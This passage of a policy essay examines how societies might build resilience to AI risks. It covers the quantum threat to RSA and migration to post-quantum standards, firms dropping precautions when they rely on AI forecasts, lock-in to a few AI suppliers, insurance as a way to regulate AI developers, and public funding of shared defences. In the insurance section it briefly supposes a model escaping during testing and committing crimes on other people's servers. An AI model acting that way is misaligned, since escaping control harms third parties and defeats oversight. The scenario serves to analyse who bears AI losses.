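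Users had to take the danger largely on trust. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and did not name the affected systems in their statement. After a briefing, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was at risk. His advice makes it harder to rely on the assurance Kovacs reported only a month earlier that RSA keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. British officials confirmed the discovery but saw "no immediate threat". Secrecy may well be right, since publishing the attack would help attackers first. But without a description of the weakness, a hospital cannot judge its exposure and an insurer cannot price it.

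A replacement exists in NIST's post-quantum standards, which the two companies say their findings do not affect. Separately, Anthropic found a new quantum attack on a kind of mathematics that several of those standards use. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from CIRG, a group that reviews such discoveries, concludes that against the current standards this attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. The group expects the attack to improve, so it recommends going ahead with the move to these standards while preparing for another. Users should combine schemes that rest on different mathematics and build systems in which engineers can quickly replace any single scheme. Standards bodies should approve more varied designs, even if some are less efficient.

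Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, likewise treats this ability to swap algorithms as the real measure of readiness. A clinic that expects to move repeatedly, rather than once, should therefore pay extra for a product that is easy to leave instead of just looking for the safest one.

Replacing vulnerable systems takes time, even for firms with large engineering staffs. Anthropic and OpenAI have such staffs and know exactly what they found, yet their migration is due to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. They had previously planned to finish several years from now. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* describes a draft NIST timetable that would discourage the use of vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. It also says that signature keys are especially hard to replace because they tend to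 stay in use longer than encryption keys.

Switching also comes too late for some data. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted information to read once they can break the encryption. A hospital that changes its encryption in 2027 does not protect patient records that thieves copied in 2026. It must also keep some of its old keys to open files it encrypted with RSA before the change.

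Private firms will do most of this work, and the big technology companies can do part of it for their customers through updates. Market incentives help explain how the change might spread, but they explain less well how it began, because the warning came from two AI laboratories and a spy agency, and the replacement came from a public standards process.

### When forecasts replace precautions

AI can also persuade firms to give up protection they already have. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022), in *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection*, model a firm that must choose between two actions without knowing which will turn out right. Without a forecast, the firm follows a rule and always takes the action that is right with probability p. Self-protection raises this probability by x. Self-insurance lowers the cost of a wrong choice from D to D − Δ. A forecast lets the firm choose afresh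 each time and is right with probability e, but using it costs f. A firm that has already paid for its precautions should adopt the forecast if

(e − p − x)(D − Δ) ≥ f

The first bracket is the gain in accuracy and the second is the value of each avoided mistake. Existing precautions reduce both, so a well-protected firm has less reason to adopt AI.

Suppose the hospital network normally relies on its records software but could buy a $5,000 AI forecast, which staff would use to decide when to switch to paper. As in the earlier example, a $20,000 security upgrade halves a 10% chance of losing $1 million, and $20,000 of backups halve the loss. The costs below are in thousands of dollars.

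| Arrangement | Chance of a wrong choice | Total cost without backups | Total cost with backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security upgrade, no forecast | 5% | 70 | 65 |
| Forecast that is right 94% of the time | 6% | 65 | 55 |
| Forecast that is right 98% of the time | 2% | 25 | 35 |

With the better forecast, the network does best to drop both the upgrade and the backups. With the weaker one, it does best to drop the upgrade but keep the backups, which are now worth more because staff make the wrong choice more often. The network accepts the extra mistakes because they cost less than the upgrade. Agrawal and colleagues prove in general that following a forecast removes the reason for self-protection, but reduces self-insurance only if the forecast is accurate enough.

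A network that had already paid for the upgrade would ignore the weaker forecast, because its rule is right 95% of the time. New organisations, and old ones whose equipment is due for renewal, would therefore be the most likely to do without the upgrade.

The basic model is better suited to a shop forecasting demand than to a hospital that fears an attack, because it assumes that a needless day of working on paper is as harmful as an attack that catches staff unprepared. When Agrawal and colleagues let one mistake be far worse than the other, fixed rules keep more of their advantage. A rule can prevent the worst mistake, whereas acting on an imperfect forecast makes it possible again. In their example, building with fire-resistant materials may remain better than relying on an AI to predict fires.

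Dropping a precaution can be sensible, because some safeguards outlive the danger they were built for. But the owner of a building that has never burned can't tell from that whether its fireproofing is excessive. Owners may therefore not know their own exposure, though the market view assumes they do. If precautions have hidden a risk, people may learn how large it was only after dropping them. An attacker may also learn to strike without triggering the forecast that a network relies on. The forecast's past accuracy would then be a poor guide, and the network would have no backups.

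### When other people bear the damage

The hospital network in this example bears all the losses from its own mistakes. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider firms that bear only part of the losses they cause. Each sector of their economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, it would be best for society if every sector returned to the old technology, but some sectors cannot.

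Before any disaster, adoption in a sector is worthwhile if the extra output exceeds the expected loss from having adopted too soon. That loss is proportional to

chance that a disaster is coming × its yearly rate of arrival × chance that the sector cannot switch back

In the worked example, the three figures start at 20%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to 0.5% a year. Each year without a disaster lowers the first figure, which falls to about 8% after 20 such years. Waiting therefore has value, because society learns about the danger while fewer sectors are stuck with it.

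The damage in the example ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, the best path takes almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower when the technology grows faster because the damage grows with the technology's power, and because a short delay matters less compared with the large gains still to come.

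A private firm makes the same calculation but counts only the damage it will bear itself. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, a firm's technology would do damage worth four times its sector's output, but the firm counts only half of that damage. At the lower growth rate, their formula implies that the firm adopts after about 29 years, although waiting about 40 would be best for society. Sectors can also adopt in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation might be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media company, so the company would adopt early even though late adoption would be better for society.

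A tax on each sector, equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore, would correct this. For the firm above, the tax would be about 71% of output at the start, which is close to a ban, and 30% after 20 quiet years. Setting it would require detailed knowledge of each sector, which supporters of markets think governments lack. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a cruder alternative, a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms in less dangerous sectors choose freely while the most dangerous sectors must wait until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind does better than leaving the choice to firms.

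The particular dates deserve little confidence. The growth rates come from a consultancy's forecast, the 20% is loosely based on a survey of AI researchers, and the claim that half of all sectors would be stuck is an assumption. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If harms come to light mainly through use, some early adoption would be worth more than the model implies. The direction of firms' error is more certain, because a firm that ignores part of the damage will always adopt at least as early as it should.

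### Few suppliers and no way back

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) examines how firms could become stuck with AI systems in British finance, where about three quarters of firms were already using AI in 2024. Shelby calls an AI component *substitutable* if the firm could bring in another model or supplier with acceptable effort, *degradable* if the firm could revert to a slower method such as manual work, and *irreducible* if losing the component would stop the service.

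The same product can belong in different classes depending on what the firm has kept. A bank might replace its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. It can return to the old rules if it maintains them, but if it deletes them to save money, a critical service now depends on a model with no replacement. An assistant that answers customers' questions is safer as long as the bank keeps enough people in its contact centre, but if the assistant works well, the bank has a reason to cut those staff.

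A second supplier may not help much. A few companies provide the leading models, and even fewer provide the computing infrastructure they run on. A bank may use one model for customer service, office tools and checking documents, consider none of these uses critical, and then lose them all at once. Each bank's choice of model may be reasonable, but no bank can see how many others have made the same choice. If hundreds have, they would all need a substitute on the same day, and the remaining suppliers might not have the capacity. Such a failure would also be difficult to insure, because the banks would all suffer losses at the same time.

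Some failures give users no clear signal to leave a system. If a bank starts serving a new kind of customer, its credit model may keep processing every application promptly while its assessments become steadily less accurate. Ordinary monitoring would miss the problem because the system never went down. Shelby therefore recommends that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it as having failed. This is much harder when the model belongs to an outside supplier that can change it without notice.

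People can also forget how to work without AI. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how this could happen in software companies. Managers see plausible output, conclude that AI has replaced a skill, and hire fewer beginners. The company then slowly loses the people who know why its systems work as they do, and the loss stays hidden until something unusual breaks. The paper synthesizes other research and does not measure how much skill any company has lost, so the speed and extent of the loss remain uncertain.

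Rohde cites a 2025 trial by the research group METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is probably weak evidence about today's tools. The programmers' mistake about their own work is more relevant to the market view, which relies on people noticing how a technology affects them.

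### Keeping the ability to leave

Firms can guard against much of this by planning their exit before they need it. Shelby suggests building a layer of software between a firm's own programs and the AI model, so that engineers can connect another supplier's model without rewriting everything. Where portability matters, the firm should also avoid features that only one supplier offers. If a critical component has no substitute, the firm needs an exit plan and should work towards making the component replaceable.

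Drills test whether the plan would work. The bank would switch off its AI assistant for a day and have the contact centre handle every call. The Romanian hospitals that went back to paper managed because staff could still admit patients by hand, and a hospital that has never tried this can't know how long it would take. Shelby holds that a documented fallback with no staff or money behind it is not a safeguard. Human oversight is a common example, because it protects a service only if the overseers still have the time and skill to take over.

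Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives some idea of what these precautions are worth to society. If the precautions halved the chance that a sector cannot switch back, the best wait before adoption in the example above would fall from about 40 years to about 30. Exit plans would then let people benefit from AI sooner, as well as limiting the damage if something went wrong.

Firms still have reasons to underinvest in backups. Spare staff, a second contract and days of practice cost money every year, and a competitor without them can charge less until a failure occurs. Much of the benefit also goes to customers and other firms. Responses to this problem therefore usually involve a requirement. British regulators already expect financial firms to identify their important services, set the longest tolerable disruption for each, and show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible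 scenario. These rules cover AI like any other technology.

Other British rules cover the suppliers themselves. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Financial regulators can then supervise the services it provides to the sector. Shelby reported in July 2026 that large AI and cloud companies were expected to be among those designated. Supervisors can see how many banks depend on one supplier, which no single bank can do. But designating a supplier does not create another one, so banks that want an alternative still need someone to build it.

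## The case for insurance as a way to spread losses and make AI safer

British regulators can require a bank to plan for the loss of a supplier. An insurer can require much the same of any firm that wants a policy, without a new law. Insurance already spreads losses, so an accident that might ruin one firm becomes a small cost to many. The more ambitious claim is that insurers will make AI companies more careful, because insurers pay for the losses.

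Scholars call this regulation by insurance, and they disagree about how often it happens. A policy also creates moral hazard, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the care the customer stops taking. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when that is likely. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, although AIUC did not fund the research.

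### From a lawsuit to a safer product

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI assistant that drafts clinical notes. The assistant records a wrong dose, and the injured patient sues. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm to others, gives the company a loss to insure. Without liability, the company would have little reason to buy such a policy, and no insurer would have influence over how the assistant works. The European Commission missed a chance to strengthen the link between liability and insurance when it withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to give people harmed by AI the same level of protection as people harmed by other technologies (Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*).

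Before selling a policy, the insurer inspects the assistant and the company behind it. An insurer that skips this step charges every company the same premium, so careful companies subsidize careless ones. The careful companies then leave, and the insurer is left with the riskiest customers, a problem known as adverse selection. Inspection also lets the insurer set premiums by risk. As with the hospital network's security upgrade, preventing errors saves the company money only if its premium then falls.

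The insurer can also set conditions, such as having a doctor confirm every dose, and refuse to pay if the company ignored them. According to Tech Policy Press, pressure from cyber insurers helped make multi-factor authentication a normal precaution, so that users need a second proof of identity besides a password. But someone has to check that customers keep to the conditions. If the company switched AI models in March and dismissed its reviewers in June, an insurer that checks only once a year wouldn't learn of either change until renewal.

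An insurer with many such customers can also advise each one on which safeguards are worth buying. It learns much of this from claims, which show what failed and how much the failure cost. If the insurer records only the payment, it can't warn the next customer about the same fault.

Insurers have commercial reasons to reduce the risks they cover. Once they have sold a policy, each accident they prevent saves them a payout. Lower risks also let them cut premiums and win customers. Trout notes that large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice.

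### The firm that could never pay

Liability is a weak deterrent for a firm whose accidents could cost more than it owns. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. A safety measure costing $20 million a year would halve that chance.

| Who bears the loss | Expected yearly loss without the measure | With the measure | Saving |
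|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| The developer, uninsured | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| The developer, fully insured at a fair price | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

The measure is worth buying for society but not for the uninsured developer, which can lose only its $5 billion. Lawyers call such a firm *judgment-proof* because it cannot pay the full damages a court might order. The firm also has little reason to insure, because full cover would cost $100 million a year and $95 million of that would pay for damage that otherwise falls on victims or taxpayers.

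Compulsory insurance is meant to close this gap by charging developers an annual premium for the risk of a disaster whose losses their owners could otherwise avoid paying. If the insurer notices the safety measure and halves the premium, the developer saves $50 million on insurance by spending $20 million on safety. Trout cites studies of environmental damage in which firms that could not pay for accidents took too little care, and reports that mandatory insurance can help.

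But no insurer is likely to sell $100 billion of cover, and Trout suggests requiring at least about $2 billion. At the fair price, this would cost the developer only $2 million a year, and the safety measure would cut the premium by $1 million, far less than the measure costs. But insurers charge much more than the fair price for dangers they cannot estimate. Those who spoke to Trout would want roughly 6–10% of the maximum payout, even for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At 8%, cover of $2 billion would cost $160 million a year, and a 25% discount for the safety measure would save the developer $40 million, twice what the measure costs. A limited mandate could therefore change the developer's behaviour if the insurer can tell which measures deserve a discount.

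A government could also deal with judgment-proof firms by requiring them to hold more assets. In some economic models, this is the better option when a firm mainly controls the probability of an accident rather than its size. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* recommends punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, because a firm already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. Courts would presumably have to award these damages after smaller accidents, while the firm could still pay.

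### Where insurance could help most

Insurance cannot improve the precautions of a firm that already takes the right amount of care. Trout therefore first looks for reasons a firm might take too little, such as a race for market share, overconfident founders or the hope of a government rescue. Customers correct some of this, since hospitals can stop buying a note-drafting assistant that gets doses wrong. But if a model escapes during testing and commits crimes on other people's servers, the victims may never have been customers. Trout concludes that insurance is most useful for large accidents that hurt third parties.

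Research on pollution insurance fits this pattern. Insurance sometimes seems to make firms behave worse when pollution is small and frequent, but it seems to reduce the harm from disasters such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. Misuse is a harder case because criminals respond to insurance too. For example, kidnappers may prefer to target insured people, and ransomware gangs insured companies.

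How much effort insurers put into assessing a risk depends largely on how much money is at stake. Inspecting a company costs about the same whether its policy is large or small, so policies above about $100 million get far more attention. With a small new risk, insurers tend to sell limited cover and learn the right price from claims, but this is too dangerous when a single claim might bankrupt them.

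Competition can also discourage insurers from making customers safer, because a customer may move to a cheaper rival after the insurer has paid for the improvements. A specialist insurer covering a whole industry keeps more of the benefit and might fund safety research. Liability alone is poorly suited to producing such research, as an essay from the Institute for Law & AI concedes, although the essay favours putting liability at the centre of AI governance.

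These considerations lead Trout to compare two kinds of mandate.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow, deep and restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and users of AI | The few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | A wide range, many of them small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may leave out catastrophes | Insurers must cover dangers such as the failure of critical infrastructure |
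| Who may provide cover | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only insurers with strong finances, and no such subsidiaries |

Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve little. Insurers would compete for thousands of small customers, exclude the worst dangers and wait for data. The largest developers would insure themselves through *captives*, subsidiaries that cover only their parent companies and are unlikely to challenge them. The narrow mandate would instead give one specialised insurer a few very large customers and a strong reason to study them.

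Compulsory insurance could also fail outright. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse much beyond $500 million, and a developer that could not buy the required insurance would have to stop work. Insurers are already pulling back from much smaller AI risks, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Trout would therefore encourage developers to insure one another, or have the government make insurers share the risk. Even then, the insurer would learn much less from claims than insurers usually do, because the disasters it covered might happen only once in decades, if at all.

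### Building the tools

For more ordinary losses, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes eight components of an "AI insurance stack". It focuses mainly on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little or no human oversight.

| Component | What insurers and others would do | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Incident data | Pool reports of failures and near misses | The Closed Claims Project in anaesthesia |
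| Catastrophe modelling | Estimate the losses if one fault hits many customers, and study ways to limit them | Hurricane models |
| Standards | Agree on safeguards that an auditor can check | Underwriters Laboratories |
| Contract design | State which AI losses a policy covers | Cyber insurance, as a warning about vague wording |
| Risk selection | Examine and test a system before insuring it | Ratings of local fire services |
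| Pricing | Set premiums by test results, amount of use and safeguards | Cyber discounts of up to 25% for good security |
| Monitoring | Repeat the tests while the policy runs | Continuous scans by cyber insurers |
| Incident response and claims | Stop the failure, find its cause and pay valid claims | Emergency hotlines for cyberattacks |

The components depend on one another. For instance, an insurer might want to exclude errors that come from another company's underlying model. It could apply that exclusion only if the seller of the note-drafting assistant had kept logs showing whether the model or the seller's own software was at fault, and a standard could require such logs. Several components are also close to public goods, so building them would take cooperation among insurers. The lead author and several co-authors work for AIUC, which maintains one of the AI standards they discuss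 and could gain from its wider use.

Underwriters Laboratories is an example of insurers setting standards. Property insurers founded it in 1894, when electrical equipment was a new cause of fires. It wrote safety standards, tested products and certified those that passed. No general law required its mark, but insurers and retailers came to expect it. Building codes later required certain products to be certified by an approved body.

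A more recent case shows how a private standard can become a rule. Underwriters Laboratories investigated devices that cut the power when a faulty wire starts to spark, and published a standard for them in 1996. The US electrical code began to require the devices in 1999. Government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell by roughly 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though we can't tell from this alone how much of the fall was due to the devices. Insurers no longer fund Underwriters Laboratories.

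The Closed Claims Project was a response to rising malpractice premiums for anaesthetists in the 1970s. Insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims, studied what had gone wrong and turned the findings into recommended practices. Anaesthetists who adopted them paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Trout and colleagues report that many people regard the project and similar insurer efforts as a major cause of these declines. Monitoring equipment also improved over the same period, so the project probably accounts for only part of the change.

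Both precedents had an advantage that AI lacks, because lessons about wiring or anaesthesia stay useful for years. An AI product may run on a different model before last year's claims are settled. The proposed pricing method therefore relies less on past losses and more on tests of the current system:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × shared risk)/(1 − profit margin)

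The first three terms give the expected loss. Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident each time the system is used, and exposure is how much it is used. The other three terms adjust for the system's design and safeguards, the industry that uses it, and the chance that one fault produces many claims at once.

Suppose tests show that the note-drafting assistant makes one harmful error in a million notes. Hospitals use it for 10 million notes a year, and each error costs $50,000, so the expected loss is $500,000 a year. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for medical use and 1.2 for shared risk, which gives $720,000. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $800,000. If the company halves the assistant's error rate, the premium falls to $400,000.

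### Can insurers recognise a careful company?

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, who studies insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that premiums will work like this. They expect insurers to set premiums based on a company's size and industry. Such premiums may keep the insurer solvent, but the company in the example would still pay $800,000 after halving its errors.

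Schwarcz and Wolff base this forecast on cyber insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand that market, in the hope that insurers would identify the best security measures and reward them with discounts. Insurers instead relied mainly on questionnaires, which can show whether a company uses multi-factor authentication but not whether some old accounts still lack it. A proper inspection requires expensive specialists, and an insurer trying to grow quickly has reason to do without them. Schwarcz and Wolff think AI systems will be at least as hard to assess, since even their developers disagree about how to make them safe. Companies also have an incentive to hide their failures, which leaves insurers with little data.

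*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), a reply published by the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that fast-changing technology makes insurance hard to price. But it is fairly cheap to attack a live AI system and see how it fails, which nobody can do with a nuclear plant. Cyber insurers have also begun to scan customers' systems continuously, and they now agree on some security measures to require. An insurer can require a minimum standard without calculating exactly how much each safeguard is worth.

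Trout also argues that crude prices are useful because they rise with activity. If the insurer charged eight cents a note, a company that doubled its output would pay twice as much and might expand more cautiously. This could help if competition is pushing developers to release AI too widely and too soon. But a careful company would pay the same per note as a careless one, so much of the expected benefit of regulation by insurance would be lost. To reward care, insurers need tests that predict claims, and they can only find out whether a test does so by comparing its results with claims over time. There may never be enough claims from catastrophes to make that comparison.

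Both sides also warn that an insurer can sometimes save more by hiring lawyers than by preventing harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers have stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, because a written report might help someone sue the company. This reduces the insurer's payout but leaves the company knowing less about how to prevent the next attack.

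Trout's remedy is to require more disclosure and make developers pay for certain catastrophes whether or not they were negligent. Insurers could then no longer save money by arguing about fault. The precedent is workers' compensation in the United States, where laws in the 1910s made employers clearly responsible for injuries. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and between 1926 and 1945 better technology and practices halved the injury rate. However, Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that liability without fault could greatly raise what potential victims pay to insure against injury, leaving them worse off unless the gain in safety outweighs the added expense.

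Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require AI companies to report harms and carry out audits and tests from the start. In cybersecurity, the US did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) suggests that better disclosure could also help insurers price and manage a wider range of AI risks. Only a government can demand records from uninsured companies, since insurers can demand them only from their own customers.

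## The case for public provision

Governments can also pay for protection that would benefit everyone but that no customer or insurer would buy. Suppose a shared defence against AI-assisted attacks costs $50 million and saves each of 1,000 firms $100,000. The total saving is $100 million, but a firm that bought the defence alone would lose $49.9 million. If the firms split the cost equally, each would pay $50,000 and come out $50,000 ahead, but any one firm would gain more if it paid nothing and the others covered the cost.

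The firms could collect pledges and return the money if the total fell short. If each firm were asked for $50,000, one refusal would leave the total short. At $60,000 each, 834 pledges would be enough, so every firm could hope to be one of the 166 that paid nothing. A tax works better because no firm can opt out.

Markets supply some shared defences. A seller that can withhold its product from anyone who doesn't pay could, for example, charge each firm $80,000 and make a profit. But this would shut out any clinic with less than $80,000 at stake, even if protecting one more clinic cost almost nothing. A single large company may also have enough at stake to pay for a defence that protects everyone. Google runs Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws in software, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it reportedly foiled an attempted attack in 2025. The case for public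 money is strongest where nobody can withhold the defence and no single beneficiary has much at stake.

The same gap between private and social benefit affects what people invent. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister and economist Andrew Leigh, argues that firms have strong reasons to develop dangerous capabilities, which bring profit or strategic advantage, but weaker reasons to develop defences, because much of the benefit goes to rivals and future generations. Leigh's subject is extinction, but the argument applies equally to a better way of securing hospital software.

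### How individual efforts add up

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions to a public good do not always add together. If each family on an island builds the sea wall along its own stretch of coast, whether the island floods depends on the lowest wall. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, only the best shot matters.

Suppose three organisations put 1, 3 and 5 units of effort into a defence. The value of one more unit depends on how their efforts combine and on who adds it.

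| Protection depends on | Protection now | If the weakest adds a unit | If the strongest adds a unit | AI-related example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 9 | 10 | 10 | Disease surveillance |
| The weakest member | 1 | 2 | 1 | Patching connected systems |
| The best single effort | 5 | 5 | 6 | Developing a vaccine or security tool |

Disease surveillance depends mostly on total effort, because each laboratory that tests samples improves the chance of spotting an outbreak early. But each laboratory can also rely on the others' work, so voluntary funding tends to fall short. Public money does the most good where testing is cheapest.

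Connected systems are often only as safe as the worst-protected one, because attackers who enter through a neglected clinic may reach the rest. A hospital may hold back on security spending because it expects others to do the same and thinks its own money would be wasted. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, recalls the same worry about American firms after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and expects it to recur with AI. A government would do better to help the clinic that is furthest behind, or to set a minimum standard for all of them, since more money for the best-protected hospital achieves nothing here.

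Only one country or company needs to develop a vaccine or security tool for others to benefit, so each has reason to wait for another to pay. Governments can offer a prize or promise to buy a product before it exists. The US government has tried a competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, working with leading AI companies to develop systems that secure critical software.

Many defences combine these patterns. One programmer can write a fix for OpenEMR, but every clinic that uses the software has to install it. Surveillance may fail in the one region that no laboratory monitors. A government that pays only for inventions may therefore leave its best tools unused in the places that need them most.

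### How far connected firms fall short

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), both of the US Federal Reserve system, model how much financial firms will underinvest in protection when an attack on one can spread to others. The protection they model is hardening, such as patching software or limiting what each AI agent can access. They call this prevention, but it is adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' sense because it leaves AI capabilities unchanged.

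The rate at which attackers compromise each firm is

Λ = λ₀(I − tAᵀ)⁻¹(1 − c)

Here Λ lists the firms' rates of compromise and c lists their levels of hardening, from 0 to 1. λ₀ is the rate for an unprotected firm with no connections. The matrix A records which firm can infect which, and t measures how strongly an infection passes along each link. The inverse matrix adds up infections over paths of every length, giving longer paths less weight, and t must be small enough for this sum to be finite.

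Firm i has an expected loss of wΛᵢ and pays κcᵢ²/2 for hardening, so each further step costs more than the last. Up to the maximum of 1, the firm's own choice and the best choice for all firms together are

own choice: cᵢ = (wλ₀/κ) × Mᵢᵢ

best for all: cᵢ = (wλ₀/κ) × zᵢ

Mᵢᵢ measures how much a compromise at firm i affects firm i itself, including through infections that spread to other firms and return. zᵢ measures its effect on all firms, including i. The theorem is that each firm chooses too little protection, with a shortfall proportional to the difference between zᵢ and Mᵢᵢ, which is the harm it can pass to others, so a firm that can infect nobody chooses the right amount.

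Suppose a supplier can infect 50 banks, none of which can infect it or one another. With the values from Nagaraj and Lee's illustration (λ₀ = 0.25, t = 0.12, w = 1 and κ = 2), the supplier hardens to 0.125, when 0.875 would be best overall. The extra hardening would cost the supplier 0.75 and save it only 0.19, but it would save the banks a total of 1.13. The supplier has no reason to harden further unless someone pays or requires it to.

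Nagaraj and Lee also simulate 200 firms, each able to infect six others on average. Their results imply that firms' hardening falls about 0.31 short of the best level on average. Requiring each firm to reach its best level cuts expected harm across the system by 39.1%, before subtracting the cost of the extra hardening. The parameters are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee leave matching them to real networks as an open problem, so the finding that firms fall short is more credible than the size of the shortfall.

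Jackson reports that researchers after 2001 suggested collaboration among firms, which makes sense if a firm is holding back because it expects others to hold back too. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, however, a firm gains the same amount from its own hardening whatever its neighbours do. Learning that they have improved gives it no new reason to improve, so an agreement among such firms would need enforcement.

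Nagaraj and Lee propose either setting a minimum level of hardening for each firm, based on how far its failure could spread, or cutting some of the links between firms. Neither measure requires the state to pay for the hardening, although a regulator would need to know how the firms connect. The argument therefore supports public rules at least as much as public spending. The case for spending is stronger when the weakest member, such as a rural clinic, could not afford to comply.

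### Resilience through ordinary policymaking

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for spreading defences across society instead of relying mainly on limits to what AI companies may release. They think such limits can delay wide access to similar capabilities by only a few months. Better defences would help whichever model an attacker used.

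The main precedent cited for public provision is computer security. The internet brought worms, programs that spread from machine to machine and did billions of dollars of damage. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, automated their testing and patched faster. Tools that find flaws at a scale no person could match have been free for years and have become a core part of defence. Defenders had an advantage in using these tools because they could examine their own systems more closely than an outsider could.

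This history is better evidence for adaptation than for public provision, since companies and the security industry did much of the adapting. During the transition, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government help might have reduced the damage. A tool that finds flaws is also less useful to hospitals that are slow to install the fixes.

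Their case is stronger for organisations that the security industry serves badly. They want investment in AI-assisted testing for those that cannot yet protect themselves, such as schools, hospitals, electricity networks, small firms and public agencies. They would also extend bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws, beyond technology companies' products.

Governments can also guard against biological attacks after an attacker has obtained information, because the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They can require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, track access to dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in these defences. As with the sea wall, any gap weakens screening, because a customer whom one company turns away can try another. Screening would also help against an attacker who never used AI.

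Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government's record on resilience has been "underwhelming". Their programme requires legislation, funding, cooperation between agencies, early warnings and quick advice to thousands of local organisations. They doubt that the federal government is good at these tasks, and blame decades of accumulating veto points and procedure. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures supported by people who disagree about AI, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They propose repairing ordinary policymaking, but give little reason to expect this to happen quickly.

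### What governments have begun to pay for

Bengio and colleagues likewise find resilience efforts uneven and largely untested. They list measures for each kind of danger. For instance, an organisation might protect itself against cyberattacks by requiring a second proof of identity, isolating infected machines and rebuilding its systems from offline copies. A country might screen DNA orders, quarantine the sick and draw on stockpiles of medicine to protect itself against a biological attack.

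The public budgets identified for adapting to advanced AI are small. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, awarded grants of up to £200,000 each, and up to £4 million in all, for projects that protect societal systems. Private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024, several thousand times the programme's total. One British programme is a poor measure of all public spending. Money for disease control or hospital security may also protect against AI risks without being labelled as AI spending, and nobody seems to have added up the total.

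Some American programmes target particular weaknesses. DARPA's TRACTOR project is developing ways to translate old software from the programming language C into Rust, which rules out many common memory errors. This is publicly funded substitution, and one good translation tool could help thousands of organisations. ARPA-H's hospital project and Project Lifeline 250 focus on getting protections into use after they have been developed.

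Philanthropic funding may turn out to be larger. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on AI resilience, though the pledge does not specify how much will go to that work. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a separate $2 million fund for research and public education. Donors can act faster than legislatures, but they choose which dangers to address, and these donors have close ties to companies that build AI.

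*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats resilience as a joint task for companies, governments and others. It describes government preparation for AI-enabled terrorism as especially urgent in the coming months. It also recommends working on the supply chains for biological, chemical and cyber threats before an attack, and preparing for the aftermath.

### Insuring incomes

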